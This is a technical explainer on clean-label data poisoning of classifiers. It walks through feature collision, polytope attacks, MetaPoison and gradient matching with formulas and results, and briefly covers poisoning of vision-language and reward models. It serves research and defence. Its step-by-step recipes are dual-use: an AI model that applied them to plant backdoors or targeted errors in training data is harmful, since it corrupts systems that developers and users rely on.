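# Clean-label data poisoning of linear models, tree ensembles and transfer learning, compared with deep networks trained end to end

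## What clean-label poisoning is, and the kinds of classifier it is aimed at

Clean-label poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors, while every example keeps the label that an honest labeller would give it. The target is a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a software file or a row of a table, to one of a fixed set of classes. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) named the attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, and most research since then has dealt with deep neural networks that recognise images. Many classifiers in daily use are of other kinds. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* that financial firms often prefer decision trees to neural networks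 because regulators want decisions that people can follow. Companies with little data commonly take a network that someone else trained and retrain only its last layer.

In supervised training, a developer gives a learning algorithm a set of labeled examples, and the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors on those examples. Each example is a list of numbers, called features, which might represent pixel values, the system functions a program calls, or an applicant's income. The trained model in effect divides the space of possible feature lists into regions, one or more per class, and the border between regions is called the decision boundary. A poisoner tries to move that boundary by contributing examples to the training set.

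Outsiders can often contribute training data easily. They can leave files on the web for data-harvesting bots to collect, or send samples straight to a system that learns from what it receives, such as a spam filter. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) catalogues these routes. *SAGE* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M just by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. In a collection of 400 million images, that is about 40,000.

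Choosing the labels is much harder, because someone else usually assigns them. Security companies, for example, buy software samples from platforms where anyone, including an attacker, may upload files. The platforms run several antivirus engines on each file and record the verdicts. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that an attacker using such a platform must work with correct labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this restriction a "label limit" in its taxonomy of attacks.

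### What control of the labels would be worth

An attacker who can set labels can simply add a copy of the one input they want misclassified (the target) to the training set under the wrong label. Shafahi and colleagues call this a one-shot attack.

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured the effect of one such copy on 30 public tables, each with two classes and at most 2,400 training rows. For each target, Alparslan replaced one training row with an exact copy of the target under the wrong label, then retrained three ordinary models. Of the targets each model had previously classified correctly, the prediction flipped for 98.7% with a random forest (many decision trees that vote), 52% with CatBoost (trees built in sequence, each correcting the ones before) and 1.8% with logistic regression, a linear model. When Alparslan repeated the experiment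 with the true label on the copy, no predictions flipped in any of the three models.

The results probably differ between models because of how the models are built. A standard random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the table and keeps splitting until the classes separate. Any given row appears in about 63% of the resamples. In a tree trained on the forged copy, the target follows the same branches as the copy and gets the forged label. Since this happens in about 63% of the trees, the forged label wins the majority vote. Logistic regression fits a single boundary to the whole table, and one row among hundreds or thousands barely moves it.

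Training on a copy of the target with its true label helps the model classify the target correctly. A clean-label attacker therefore has to find a different example whose correct label pushes the model towards misclassifying the target.

### Three goals

A **targeted attack** changes a model's prediction on one chosen target and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's message, but it can send its own messages to people inside the organisation that runs the filter, and the filter learns from those messages.

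A **backdoor attack** trains a model to predict a chosen class whenever a pattern, called the trigger, is present. *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision system that fails to detect any person wearing a shirt with a certain symbol. The attacker has to poison the training data and later wear the shirt, but the same poisoned model works on any number of inputs containing the trigger.

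An **availability attack** lowers a model's overall accuracy, ideally until its owner stops using it. The classic target is SpamBayes, a spam filter built on a very simple classifier that scores each message by its words. Goldblum and colleagues describe how attackers can send it spam full of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. The labels are clean because a person reading the attacker's messages would also call them spam.

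Terms vary between papers. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call availability attacks "indiscriminate" in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, and Schwarzschild and colleagues call attacks without a backdoor "triggerless".

### The victims

Classifiers differ in what their training data can change, and so in what a poisoner can reach.

| Victim | What training can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
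| Linear model on given features | The tilt and position of a flat boundary | The features |
| Nearest neighbours on given features | The stored points that vote on a new input | The features and the measure of distance |
| Tree ensemble on given features | The splits, and the class or score at the end of each branch | The features |
| Frozen-extractor training | The boundary of a new final layer | The learned features |
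| End-to-end fine-tuning | The features and the final layer, from a pretrained start | The network's architecture |
| Training from scratch | The features and the final layer, from a random start | The network's architecture |

"Given features" are columns that somebody chose beforehand and that training cannot change. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class based on whether the sum is above or below a threshold. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples instead of fitting a boundary, and classifies a new input by a vote among the closest ones. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000, and a tree ensemble combines many trees. Random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are tree ensembles.

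A deep network has a feature extractor, which turns the raw input into a vector of learned features, and a head, usually a linear layer, which turns that vector into a class. In frozen-extractor training, the developer keeps somebody else's extractor and trains only a new head. The victim is then a linear model again, but the attacker edits pixels while the head receives learned features. This helps the attacker, because a small change to the pixels can change the features a great deal. Feature collision, the best-known attack on such systems, relies on that effect. When all the layers are trained, the poison also changes how the network computes its features.

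Researchers use these names inconsistently. Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for the case where only the classifier on top changes, while others use it for updating every layer. Shafahi and colleagues use "end-to-end training" for training that began from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first to report successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from random initial weights. Two success rates reported under the same name may therefore belong in different rows of the table.

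Of the main clean-label targeted attacks that NIST reviews, researchers had tested all but one on images alone. The exception is StingRay, which Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues ran against a linear model and a random forest as well as neural networks in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018).

### What counts as clean

A person, or something that stands in for one, labels each image, and the poison must still look like its class. The attacker usually starts with a base example, an ordinary image from the class they want the model to predict, and changes its pixels slightly. Some published attacks have not kept the poison looking like its class. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran several attacks that had been presented as clean-label and found that one made a cat unrecognisable and another obscured an airplane with noise.

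Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguishes a clean label from a clean sample. For example, as noise is added to a handwritten zero, the tampering becomes obvious, yet anybody would still call the digit a zero. The noisy zero meets the definition of clean-label poisoning at the start of this section, but a curator looking for tampering would reject it. Researchers who experiment with images therefore mostly follow a stricter standard, under which the sample must also look clean.

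In malware detection, the poison is a harmless program with some features altered. It is clean if antivirus engines still classify it as harmless, so no person needs to inspect it. The alterations can be large, but the file should still run, so the attacker can't change some features and can give others only certain values. Severi and colleagues confined even their least restricted attacker to values that already occur in benign files. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), the attacker also modifies benign files without changing their labels.

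In some tables the label records an event, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. No one decides that label by reading the row, so the other columns can take almost any value without making the label wrong. Pleiter and colleagues tried triggers that set a column 10% beyond its normal range, and others that set columns to their most common values. In the clean-label version of the attack, they left the label unchanged. A categorical column may accept only listed values, and an extreme number stands out as an outlier. But "clean" is a weaker claim here than it is for a picture, because the label can still be correct when the rest of the row no longer describes the borrower.

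### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of tries that end in the class the attacker wants, but a "try" means different things for different goals. For a backdoor, the experimenter trains one poisoned model and shows it many test inputs with the trigger. Pleiter and colleagues write the rate as

ASR = (1/m) · Σⱼ 1[F(x̂ⱼ) = yₜ],

where F is the poisoned model, x̂₁ to x̂ₘ are the triggered inputs, yₜ is the attacker's class, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack, every try requires a freshly poisoned training set, a retrained model and a check on a single target. That is expensive, so experiments tend to be small. Schwarzschild and colleagues found earlier papers that rested on 10, 30 or 50 trials, some of them with one fixed pair of classes, and ran 100 trials with random pairs instead. The standard error of a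 rate p over N trials is √(p(1−p)/N). At a true rate of 50% that is about 16 percentage points for 10 trials and 5 points for 100. Alparslan's rule of counting only targets that the clean model gets right is a sensible one, because otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes pass for successes. An availability attack has no success rate in this sense; its measure is the fall in test accuracy.

The poisoning budget is the number of examples the attacker may add or alter, given as a count or a share. A share depends on what it is measured against. The poisons in *Narcissus* (2022), a backdoor attack on image classifiers, make up 0.5% of their class and 0.05% of the whole training set. Using the same share also does not make two experiments comparable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend.

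The perturbation bound ε limits how far any single input value of a poison p may differ from the corresponding value in its base example b, written ‖p − b‖∞ ≤ ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common choice for ε is 8/255, so no pixel value changes by more than 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. One well-known attack allowed 25.5 steps, and the original feature-collision attack had no fixed bound. When Schwarzschild and colleagues imposed the limit of 8 steps, every attack they tested became markedly less effective. Tabular data has no natural equivalent because its columns come in different units, so researchers tend to count altered features instead.

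Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim's model and its weights. A black-box attacker does not, and typically builds poisons against a substitute model in the hope that they also work on the real one. Suciu and colleagues find this division too coarse and describe an attacker by four things: the features the attacker can read, the learning algorithm they assume, the training examples they have seen, and the features they can change. This description suits security products well because their makers often hide some of the features while the algorithm is public. A targeted attacker must also know the target in advance, an assumption that Cinà and colleagues say earlier work tended to leave unstated.

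### Famous attacks that are not clean-label

Some of the evidence on linear models comes from attacks on support vector machines (SVMs), which in their basic form are linear classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side. The best-known attack is in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). The attacker chooses the poison's label, copies a point from the opposite class and flips its label, then shifts its features step by step in the direction that most increases the SVM's error on held-out data. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single poison raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. During this process, a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened at the bottom and began to resemble a 1, but the method does not require the result to be something a person would call a 1. A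 later study, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), also starts from a flipped label.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) says the 2012 attack is not clean-label because it requires control over labelling. But Qiu's comparison table lists it as clean-label, so surveys are unreliable on this point. Newer work on tabular data calls for the same caution, since *CatBack* (2025), a backdoor attack on neural networks for such data, is explicitly a "dirty label" method.

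Attacks that rely on control of the labels can rank learners in opposite orders. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 5% to 20% of the training labels on two image datasets clearly damaged logistic regression and a linear SVM, while a random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy. Alparslan's attack with a single mislabelled copy nearly always fooled a random forest but hardly ever fooled logistic regression. If the ranking can reverse when the attacker merely changes goals, there is little reason to expect either ranking to hold for poisons whose labels are correct.

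## A pretrained network with a new final layer

In the best-known test of frozen-extractor training, one correctly labelled photograph per target flipped the prediction every time. With two classes, the new head in such training amounts to logistic regression on learned features. Logistic regression nearly always withstood Alparslan's single mislabelled copy, but that does not show that a linear head is hard to poison.

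Part of the explanation is probably that small pixel edits can cause large changes in learned features. The new final layer of a large network may also have more weights than there are training images, which can let it fit one odd example while still fitting the others.

### Feature collision, step by step

Shafahi and colleagues start with a target t, say a photograph of a fish, and a base example b, a photograph of a dog. Let f(x) be the feature vector that the frozen network computes for image x just before the final layer. The attacker looks for the image x that minimises

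‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The feature term is small when the network computes nearly the same features for the poison as for the fish, and the pixel term is small when the poison still looks like the dog. The attacker tunes the constant β, which sets the balance between the two terms, until a person would not suspect tampering.

Starting from x = b, the attack alternates two updates with step size λ:

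1. x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²
2. x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

Update 1 changes the pixels in the direction that brings the features closer to the target's. Update 2 pulls every pixel part of the way back towards the dog photograph. For example, if λβ is 0.25 and update 1 has moved a pixel from its original value of 100 to 140, update 2 returns it to (140 + 25)/1.25 = 132. After many rounds, the pixels settle where the two updates balance.

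The attacker then leaves the poison where the developer will collect it. A labeller correctly labels it "dog", and the developer trains a new head on the clean images and the poison. The head receives only feature vectors, and the poison's vector is nearly the same as the fish's. The poison therefore acts like the mislabelled copy in the one-shot attack, even though its label is correct.

The attacker must know the extractor's weights but does not need the victim's other training images. Knowing the weights is realistic when the victim uses a public network, since the attacker can download the same one.

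### Why the target follows the poison

Suppose the trained head gives a feature vector z the score s(z) = w·z + a, and predicts the attacker's class when the score is positive. Suppose also that the head fits the poison p with a margin m, meaning s(f(p)) = m > 0. The target's score is then

s(f(t)) = m + w·(f(t) − f(p)) ≥ m − ‖w‖ · ‖f(t) − f(p)‖.

The inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors is at least minus the product of their lengths. So if ‖w‖ times the feature distance is below m, the target's score is positive and the model assigns it to the poison's class. Geometrically, m/‖w‖ is the poison's distance from the decision boundary, and any point closer to the poison than that must be on the same side. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the score for the poison's class and the score for each other class.

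For example, suppose a head has two features, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = −1, so w has length 1. A poison at (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, so m = 1. A target at (1.7, 0.6) is 0.5 away from the poison and scores 0.5, which puts it in the attacker's class. A target at (1.1, −0.2) is 1.5 away and scores −0.5, so it stays in its own class. A target 1.5 away in some other direction might still flip, because the condition is sufficient for success but not necessary.

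The attack fails when the head does not fit the poison, or when the target is further from the poison than the decision boundary is. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can stop the head from fitting the poison. Suppose a clean fish lies 0.5 from the poison in feature space. To score the poison at +1 and the fish at −1, the head needs a weight vector of length at least 2/0.5 = 4. If the penalty keeps the length at 1, the two scores can differ by at most 0.5, so a head that scores the fish at −1 must score the poison at −0.5 or lower, which is still on the fish side.

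Many clean points near the target have a similar effect. If nine clean fish have exactly the same features as the poison, no head can separate them from it, and the training loss on these ten points is lowest when the head gives "dog" a probability of one in ten. If the clean fish are merely close, the head may separate the poison from them, but the boundary then passes near the poison, so the poison's features must match the target's more closely for the attack to work.

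The distance in the derivation is between features computed by the victim's network. If the attacker uses a different extractor, a poison that almost coincides with the target in the attacker's feature space may be far from it in the victim's. The same can happen if the victim goes on to train every layer.

### One poison against 1,099 targets

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, an image network trained on ImageNet. They froze the other layers and trained a new final layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. After removing test images that duplicated training images, they had 1,099 left. They attacked each one separately with a single poison image, retraining the final layer from random weights each time.

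All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence in the wrong class of 99.6%. They lowered accuracy on the test images from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 in the worst case, so a developer checking overall accuracy would have noticed nothing. A variant that limited every pixel change to 2 steps out of 255 also succeeded 100% of the time.

The boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees, measured as the angle between the weight vectors of the clean and poisoned heads. Most of the turn happened in the first pass through the training data. The boundary can turn this far with almost no loss of accuracy because the clean images hardly vary along some directions in feature space, and tilting the boundary along those directions changes few of their scores.

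Shafahi and colleagues caution against generalising from the 100% result. The head had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit almost any labels, including the poison's. This secures the margin m in the derivation, so the attacker only has to make the distance small enough. They stopped the optimisation once a poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two training images.

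When the researchers added cats as a third class, again with 900 images, the attack succeeded on all 100 targets they tried. The clean model's accuracy was 96.4%. They expect similar results on other many-class problems as long as there are fewer training images than weights in the final layer, which has one weight per feature for each class. Here there were about 2,700 images and 6,144 weights.

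### The earlier influence-function attack

The dog-versus-fish task came from Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, who had poisoned the same kind of head by another method. They estimated how a small change to a training image z would alter the loss on the target t once the developer retrained the head:

−(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z).

Here n is the number of training images and L is the loss. ∇L is the gradient with respect to the head's weights, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels of z. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change in each direction. The formula gives one number per pixel. Koh and Liang moved each pixel a small step in the direction that raised the target's loss, retrained the head, and repeated this up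 to 100 times.

The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped 335 of those 591 predictions, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In a separate test on 30 photographs of one author's dog, altering a single training image flipped 16 predictions at once. That training image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image.

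Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% with this 57%, but the two attacks worked under different limits. Koh and Liang required each altered image to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. Their poison would be identical to the clean photograph if saved as an ordinary 8-bit file, so their result shows how sensitive the final layer is more than how a real attacker would proceed. Even the tighter variant of feature collision allowed each pixel to change by 2 whole 8-bit steps.

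Small edits suffice because they cause relatively large changes in the network's final feature layer. Koh and Liang found that the altered images moved in pixel space by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the final feature layer they moved by about as much as the average distance in that layer. They also found that the attack pushed images along directions in which the training data vary little, and they expected the attack to get harder as the training set grows.

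### Surrounding the target

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* found that a collision built on substitute networks often fails to transfer to an extractor the attacker does not know. Forcing hundreds or thousands of feature values to match in many networks at once also tends to leave visible traces of the target in the poison. For example, one hook image altered to collide with a fish image contained a faint fish.

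The same work introduced Convex Polytope, which asks for less. Several poisons together surround the target in feature space, and none of them has to match it. In mathematical terms the target should be a convex combination of the poisons, f(t) = Σⱼ αⱼ f(pⱼ), where the weights αⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. A linear head that puts every poison in the attacker's class must then put the target there too:

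- Because s is linear plus a constant and the αⱼ add up to 1, s(f(t)) = Σⱼ αⱼ s(f(pⱼ)).
- Every s(f(pⱼ)) is positive, and a weighted average of positive numbers is positive.

The converse also holds. If the target lies outside the region that the poisons span, some linear head puts all the poisons in one class and the target in another. The boundary of one such head passes between the target and the nearest point of the region, at right angles to the line that joins them. The attack therefore succeeds against every linear head that fits the poisons if and only if the target lies inside the region.

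To build the poisons, the attacker minimises the gap between f(t) and the best convex combination, summed over all the substitute networks, while keeping each pixel within a fixed bound. The weights αⱼ may differ between networks. In each round, the attacker first finds the best weights for the current poisons and then adjusts the pixels.

In the experiments, the victim networks had new final layers trained on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Five of the 500 were poisoned images of ships, meant to make the victims classify a particular frog as a ship. The attacker had 18 substitute networks of six designs and could change each pixel by up to 25.5 steps. The victims were new networks of those six designs and two others. Convex Polytope's success rate was near or above 50% on most victims, while feature collision, using the same substitutes, never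 exceeded 50% on any. The victims were also trained until they fitted all 500 images, which favours the attacker for the same reason as in the InceptionV3 test.

The guarantee rarely applies in full to an unknown extractor. Five points span a region of at most four dimensions, while feature vectors typically have hundreds, so the target will almost never lie exactly inside that region in a network the attacker never used. By the earlier margin argument, the target still flips if it is close enough to the region that ‖w‖ times its distance is less than the smallest margin among the poisons.

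Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that Convex Polytope stops improving once the target is just inside the region, so the target can easily fall outside it in another network. They therefore fix all the weights at 1/k, where k is the number of poisons, so that the attack minimises the distance between f(t) and the plain average of the poisons' features. This puts the target at the centre of the region, where it is more likely to stay inside in another network.

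Even weights also help by averaging out errors in the poisons' features. Suppose each poison's features shift relative to the target's by an independent random error of variance σ² when the attack moves to an unknown extractor. The error in their weighted combination then has variance σ²Σⱼαⱼ², which is smallest when the weights are equal. Five equal weights give 0.2σ², while weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.4σ² because one poison's error dominates. Aghakhani and colleagues found that Convex Polytope's weights were about as uneven as the second set. The weights' average entropy, a measure of evenness, was roughly 1.70 bits, compared with 1.77 for the second set and 2.32 for five equal weights. When the researchers fixed the weights at nine other settings, the more even settings generally did better, especially on network designs the attacker had not used.

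Bullseye Polytope was modestly more successful than Convex Polytope and much faster. On the same ship-and-frog task, its success rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average when it also averaged each poison's features over three random variants of every substitute network. Without that averaging, it took 47 minutes of computing to make five poisons, compared with 1,002 for Convex Polytope, because it doesn't have to search for weights. With ten poisons and a shorter run, Bullseye Polytope had a success rate of 57.75% and took 7 minutes, compared with 51.25% and 603 minutes for Convex Polytope.

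The ship-and-frog pair was somewhat easier to attack than average. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 47.25% of the time on that pair, and 40.8% of the time over all 90 ordered pairs of classes, with five targets per pair. When the substitutes shared no training images with the victim's extractor, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, and centring hardly helped. Keeping the extractor's training data private therefore gives a developer some protection, though that success rate is still high for an attack that alters five images.

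Aghakhani and colleagues found that in most failed attacks, clean images of the target's own class lay close to the target in the victim's feature space, and the head sometimes put a few of the poisons in that class too. Allowing larger pixel changes did little about this. Success rose from 4.5% at a bound of about 2.5 steps to 33% at about 7.5 and 40% at about 13, but stayed near that level even at 76 steps. Adding poisons helped more, raising success from 28% with three to 57.75% with ten, because they could outnumber the clean neighbours.

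All the attacks so far target one exact image, but two photographs of the same object are rarely identical. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore centred the poisons on the average features of several photographs of a car, taken from different angles. Using five photographs instead of one raised the attack's success rate on unseen views of the same car by over 16 percentage points, to 49.6%, without adding more poisons.

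### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The results above date from 2017 to 2021. In newer experiments on classifiers, averaging again beat feature collision by a wide margin when the attacker knew the extractor, and feature collision did far worse than it had on InceptionV3.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, froze a ResNet-18 and trained a new head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of them poisoned. They ranked targets by how confidently clean models classified them correctly, averaged over all of training and 100 runs. The table below lists the targets with the highest averages as hard to attack and those with the lowest as easy. By the end of training, the clean models classified all of these targets correctly. In *SAGE*, which is mainly about a defence, the victim reused a ResNet-18 known to the attacker and trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10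 images, 500 of them poisoned.

| Test | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, hard targets | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, easy targets | 28.4% | 94.7% |
| *SAGE*, pixel bound of 8 steps | 15% | 100% |
| *SAGE*, pixel bound of 16 steps | 25% | 100% |
| *SAGE*, pixel bound of 22 steps | 35% | 95% |

Each figure in *SAGE* is based on 20 trials, so small differences between its rows may be due to chance, but the gap between the two attacks is far too large for chance to explain.

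Spare weights alone cannot explain when collision works. ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so a ten-class head has 5,120 weights. By Shafahi and colleagues' count, that should be enough to fit the 2,500 images in Xu and colleagues' test, yet collision mostly failed there. Bullseye Polytope often succeeded against the same kind of head with the same number of poisons, which suggests that the obstacle was the distance to the target. Under a tight pixel limit, it is hard to bring every poison close to the target but much easier to bring their average close, because the errors of individual poisons can cancel out. A close average can be enough because a linear head's score at the average is the average of its scores on the poisons.

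The split between hard and easy targets also fits the derivation. An image that clean models classify correctly and confidently throughout training probably has many clean neighbours from its own class and lies far from the decision boundary. Published success rates for randomly chosen targets are therefore poor predictors of success against any particular image. An attacker who can choose among several targets will do better than the average, and one who needs a specific, typical image will do worse.

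ResNet-18 dates from 2015, and developers now often start from much larger encoders trained on images paired with text. Recent attacks on those encoders also use feature collision, but they target other kinds of model than classifiers with a new final layer. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) targets reward models, which score generated images according to human preferences and often contain a frozen encoder such as CLIP. The attacker submits an ordinary-looking image that annotators honestly prefer but whose features match those of another concept, and the reward model learns to score that concept highly. Shadowcast, described in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), targets models that answer questions about pictures and crafts its poisons using such a model's vision encoder. It made these models mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden, and it worked across several model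 designs and after image compression.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) also attacks pretrained encoders by matching features, but the attacker alters the image at test time instead of poisoning the training data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisons the training data with pixel changes of at most 8 steps. The models it attacks include the vision-language families Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. These models learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and their training also adjusts small sets of weights added inside the network, so the margin argument for a linear head does not directly apply to them.

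## Networks trained end to end

When a developer trains every layer, the features that a collision relies on can change. Training can then fit the poison by moving its features away from the target's instead of rotating the decision boundary, so the margin argument for a frozen extractor no longer holds.

### The poison moves and the target stays behind

Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a small version of AlexNet, an early deep image network, on CIFAR-10. They trained the network on clean images for 200 passes through the data, reaching 74.5% test accuracy. They then added the poison and updated all the layers for ten more passes, so the experiment tested end-to-end fine-tuning rather than training from scratch.

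The target was an image of an airplane, and the base example was an image of a frog. Before the extra training, the poison and the target had nearly the same features. Afterwards, the poison's features were close to those of the other frogs, while the target's were still close to those of the other airplanes. The decision boundary had hardly rotated, unlike in the test with the frozen InceptionV3 network.

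Their explanation is that a collision exploits flaws in the early layers, which respond to certain faint pixel patterns as if they belonged to an airplane. The poison pairs such a pattern with the label "frog", so training on it corrects the flaw. Developers do this deliberately in adversarial training, a defence in which they train the model on correctly labelled images that have been altered to fool it. A lone collision poison can therefore make the network better at telling the poison from the target.

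### Fifty poisons with a faint copy of the target

The remedy Shafahi and colleagues tried was to blend the target into each base example before running the collision procedure:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b.

At an opacity γ of 0.3, a pixel with value 100 in the frog and 200 in the airplane becomes 130. The blend gives the poison some of the airplane's real shapes and colours, which early layers can't discard as easily as a faint artificial pattern. The researchers also made each poison from a different base image so that no single correction to the early layers would separate all the poisons from the target.

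With 50 such poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. Attacks meant to make the network classify airplanes as frogs succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes, and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence. The boundary again turned by only a fraction of a degree. In the successful attacks, the target's features moved into the poisons' class.

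On one example target, the attack failed when the researchers left out either the blending or the collision step, or made all 50 poisons from the same frog. They judged that an unsuspecting labeller would still call the blended images frogs. But a pixel change of 30 steps is far above the usual limit of 8, and they conceded that the frogs made for airplane targets did not always look clean.

### Looking ahead through training

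When a network is trained from scratch, the attacker has no pretrained extractor in which to make features collide. Poisoning the network is a two-level optimisation problem, in which the attacker chooses poisons to minimise the target's loss, computed with the attacker's chosen class as the label. That loss depends on the weights the victim reaches by minimising the ordinary training loss on the clean images and the poisons together.

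He, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* that attackers can solve this problem almost exactly for linear models such as logistic regression and SVMs. A deep network's final weights can vary widely with its random initialization and the order of its training images. Tracing one pixel's effect through tens of thousands of updates is also impractical.

The method in *MetaPoison* follows the victim's training for only two updates at a time. Let θ₀ be the current weights of a substitute network, α the step size of its training, and β the step size for changing the poisons:

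- θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀)
- θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁)
- poisons ← poisons − β∇L_adv(θ₂)

L_train is the training loss, and L_adv is the loss on the target with the attacker's class as its label. The last gradient is taken with respect to the poisons' pixels, and it exists because those pixels affect θ₂ through the training gradients. Two updates are rarely enough to change the target's predicted class, but similar small effects accumulate over the victim's training.

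Poisons made this way on a single network were ineffective against new networks. The attacker therefore uses 24 substitute networks, each at a different stage of training, and averages the results. After every change to the poisons, each substitute trains for one more pass through the data. A substitute that reaches the last stage restarts from new random weights. In one comparison over 100 victims, the success rate was 60% with these restarts and 51% without them. Making 500 poisons took about six hours on one graphics processor.

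The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 steps and shift the colours slightly. The experimenters poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and trained six new victim networks from random weights for each of ten targets. The attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time across three network designs and two pairs of classes, while feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. Success fell sharply when the poisoned share was cut from 1% to 0.1%, although even one altered dog image occasionally caused a network to misclassify the target bird.

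Whether an attack succeeds also depends partly on the random seed used in training. The experimenters trained 72 networks at each of several poisoning budgets, with the same bird image as the target. With 5% of the training set poisoned, nearly all of the networks classified the bird as a dog. With 0.5% poisoned, some did and others didn't, although only the random seed differed between those runs.

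Plots of the features in one successful attack show the target, a bird, moving into the poisons' class, dog, during training, although the poisons never collide with it in feature space. In the early layers, the poisoned dog images lay among the birds. They joined the other dogs only in the last feature layer, and the target moved with them. Shafahi and colleagues had seen a similar movement with their blended poisons, but in this attack the bird was not blended into the dog images.

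The same paper applies its method to all three ways of training a network:

| Victim's training | Poisons | Share of training set | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen extractor, dogs and fish | 1 | about 0.05% | 10 of 10 targets |
| End-to-end fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 | about 25 | 0.05% | 100% |
| Training from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 40–90% |

The networks and datasets differ between rows, so the table is not a controlled comparison. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker also built the poisons from the exact weights the victim started with. An attacker doesn't know the starting weights when the victim initializes them randomly, which probably accounts for much of the twentyfold difference in budget.

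### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Witches' Brew* that the look-ahead method would need over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Their own attack, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

The mislabelled copy in the one-shot attack works because its gradient teaches the network the wrong class. A clean-label attacker can instead look for correctly labelled images whose combined gradient points the same way. Write g_t for the gradient of the target's loss under the attacker's class, and g_p for the sum of the poisons' gradients under their own correct labels. Both are with respect to all the network's weights. The attacker minimises

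B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a network trained on clean data, keep its weights fixed, and compute g_t.
2. Choose training images from the attacker's class and add small random changes within the perturbation bound.
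3. Shift, crop or flip these images at random, as a victim might during training, and compute g_p and B.
4. Adjust the pixels to lower B, and bring any pixel that exceeds the bound back to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 250 times.
6. Run the whole search from eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, one in an early layer and one in the head, and g_t is (3, 4), which has length 5. One poison has the gradient (2, 0) and another has (0, 2). Their cosines with g_t are 0.6 and 0.8. But their sum is (2, 2), which has length 2.83, and its cosine with g_t is 14/(5 × 2.83) = 0.99, so B is 0.01.

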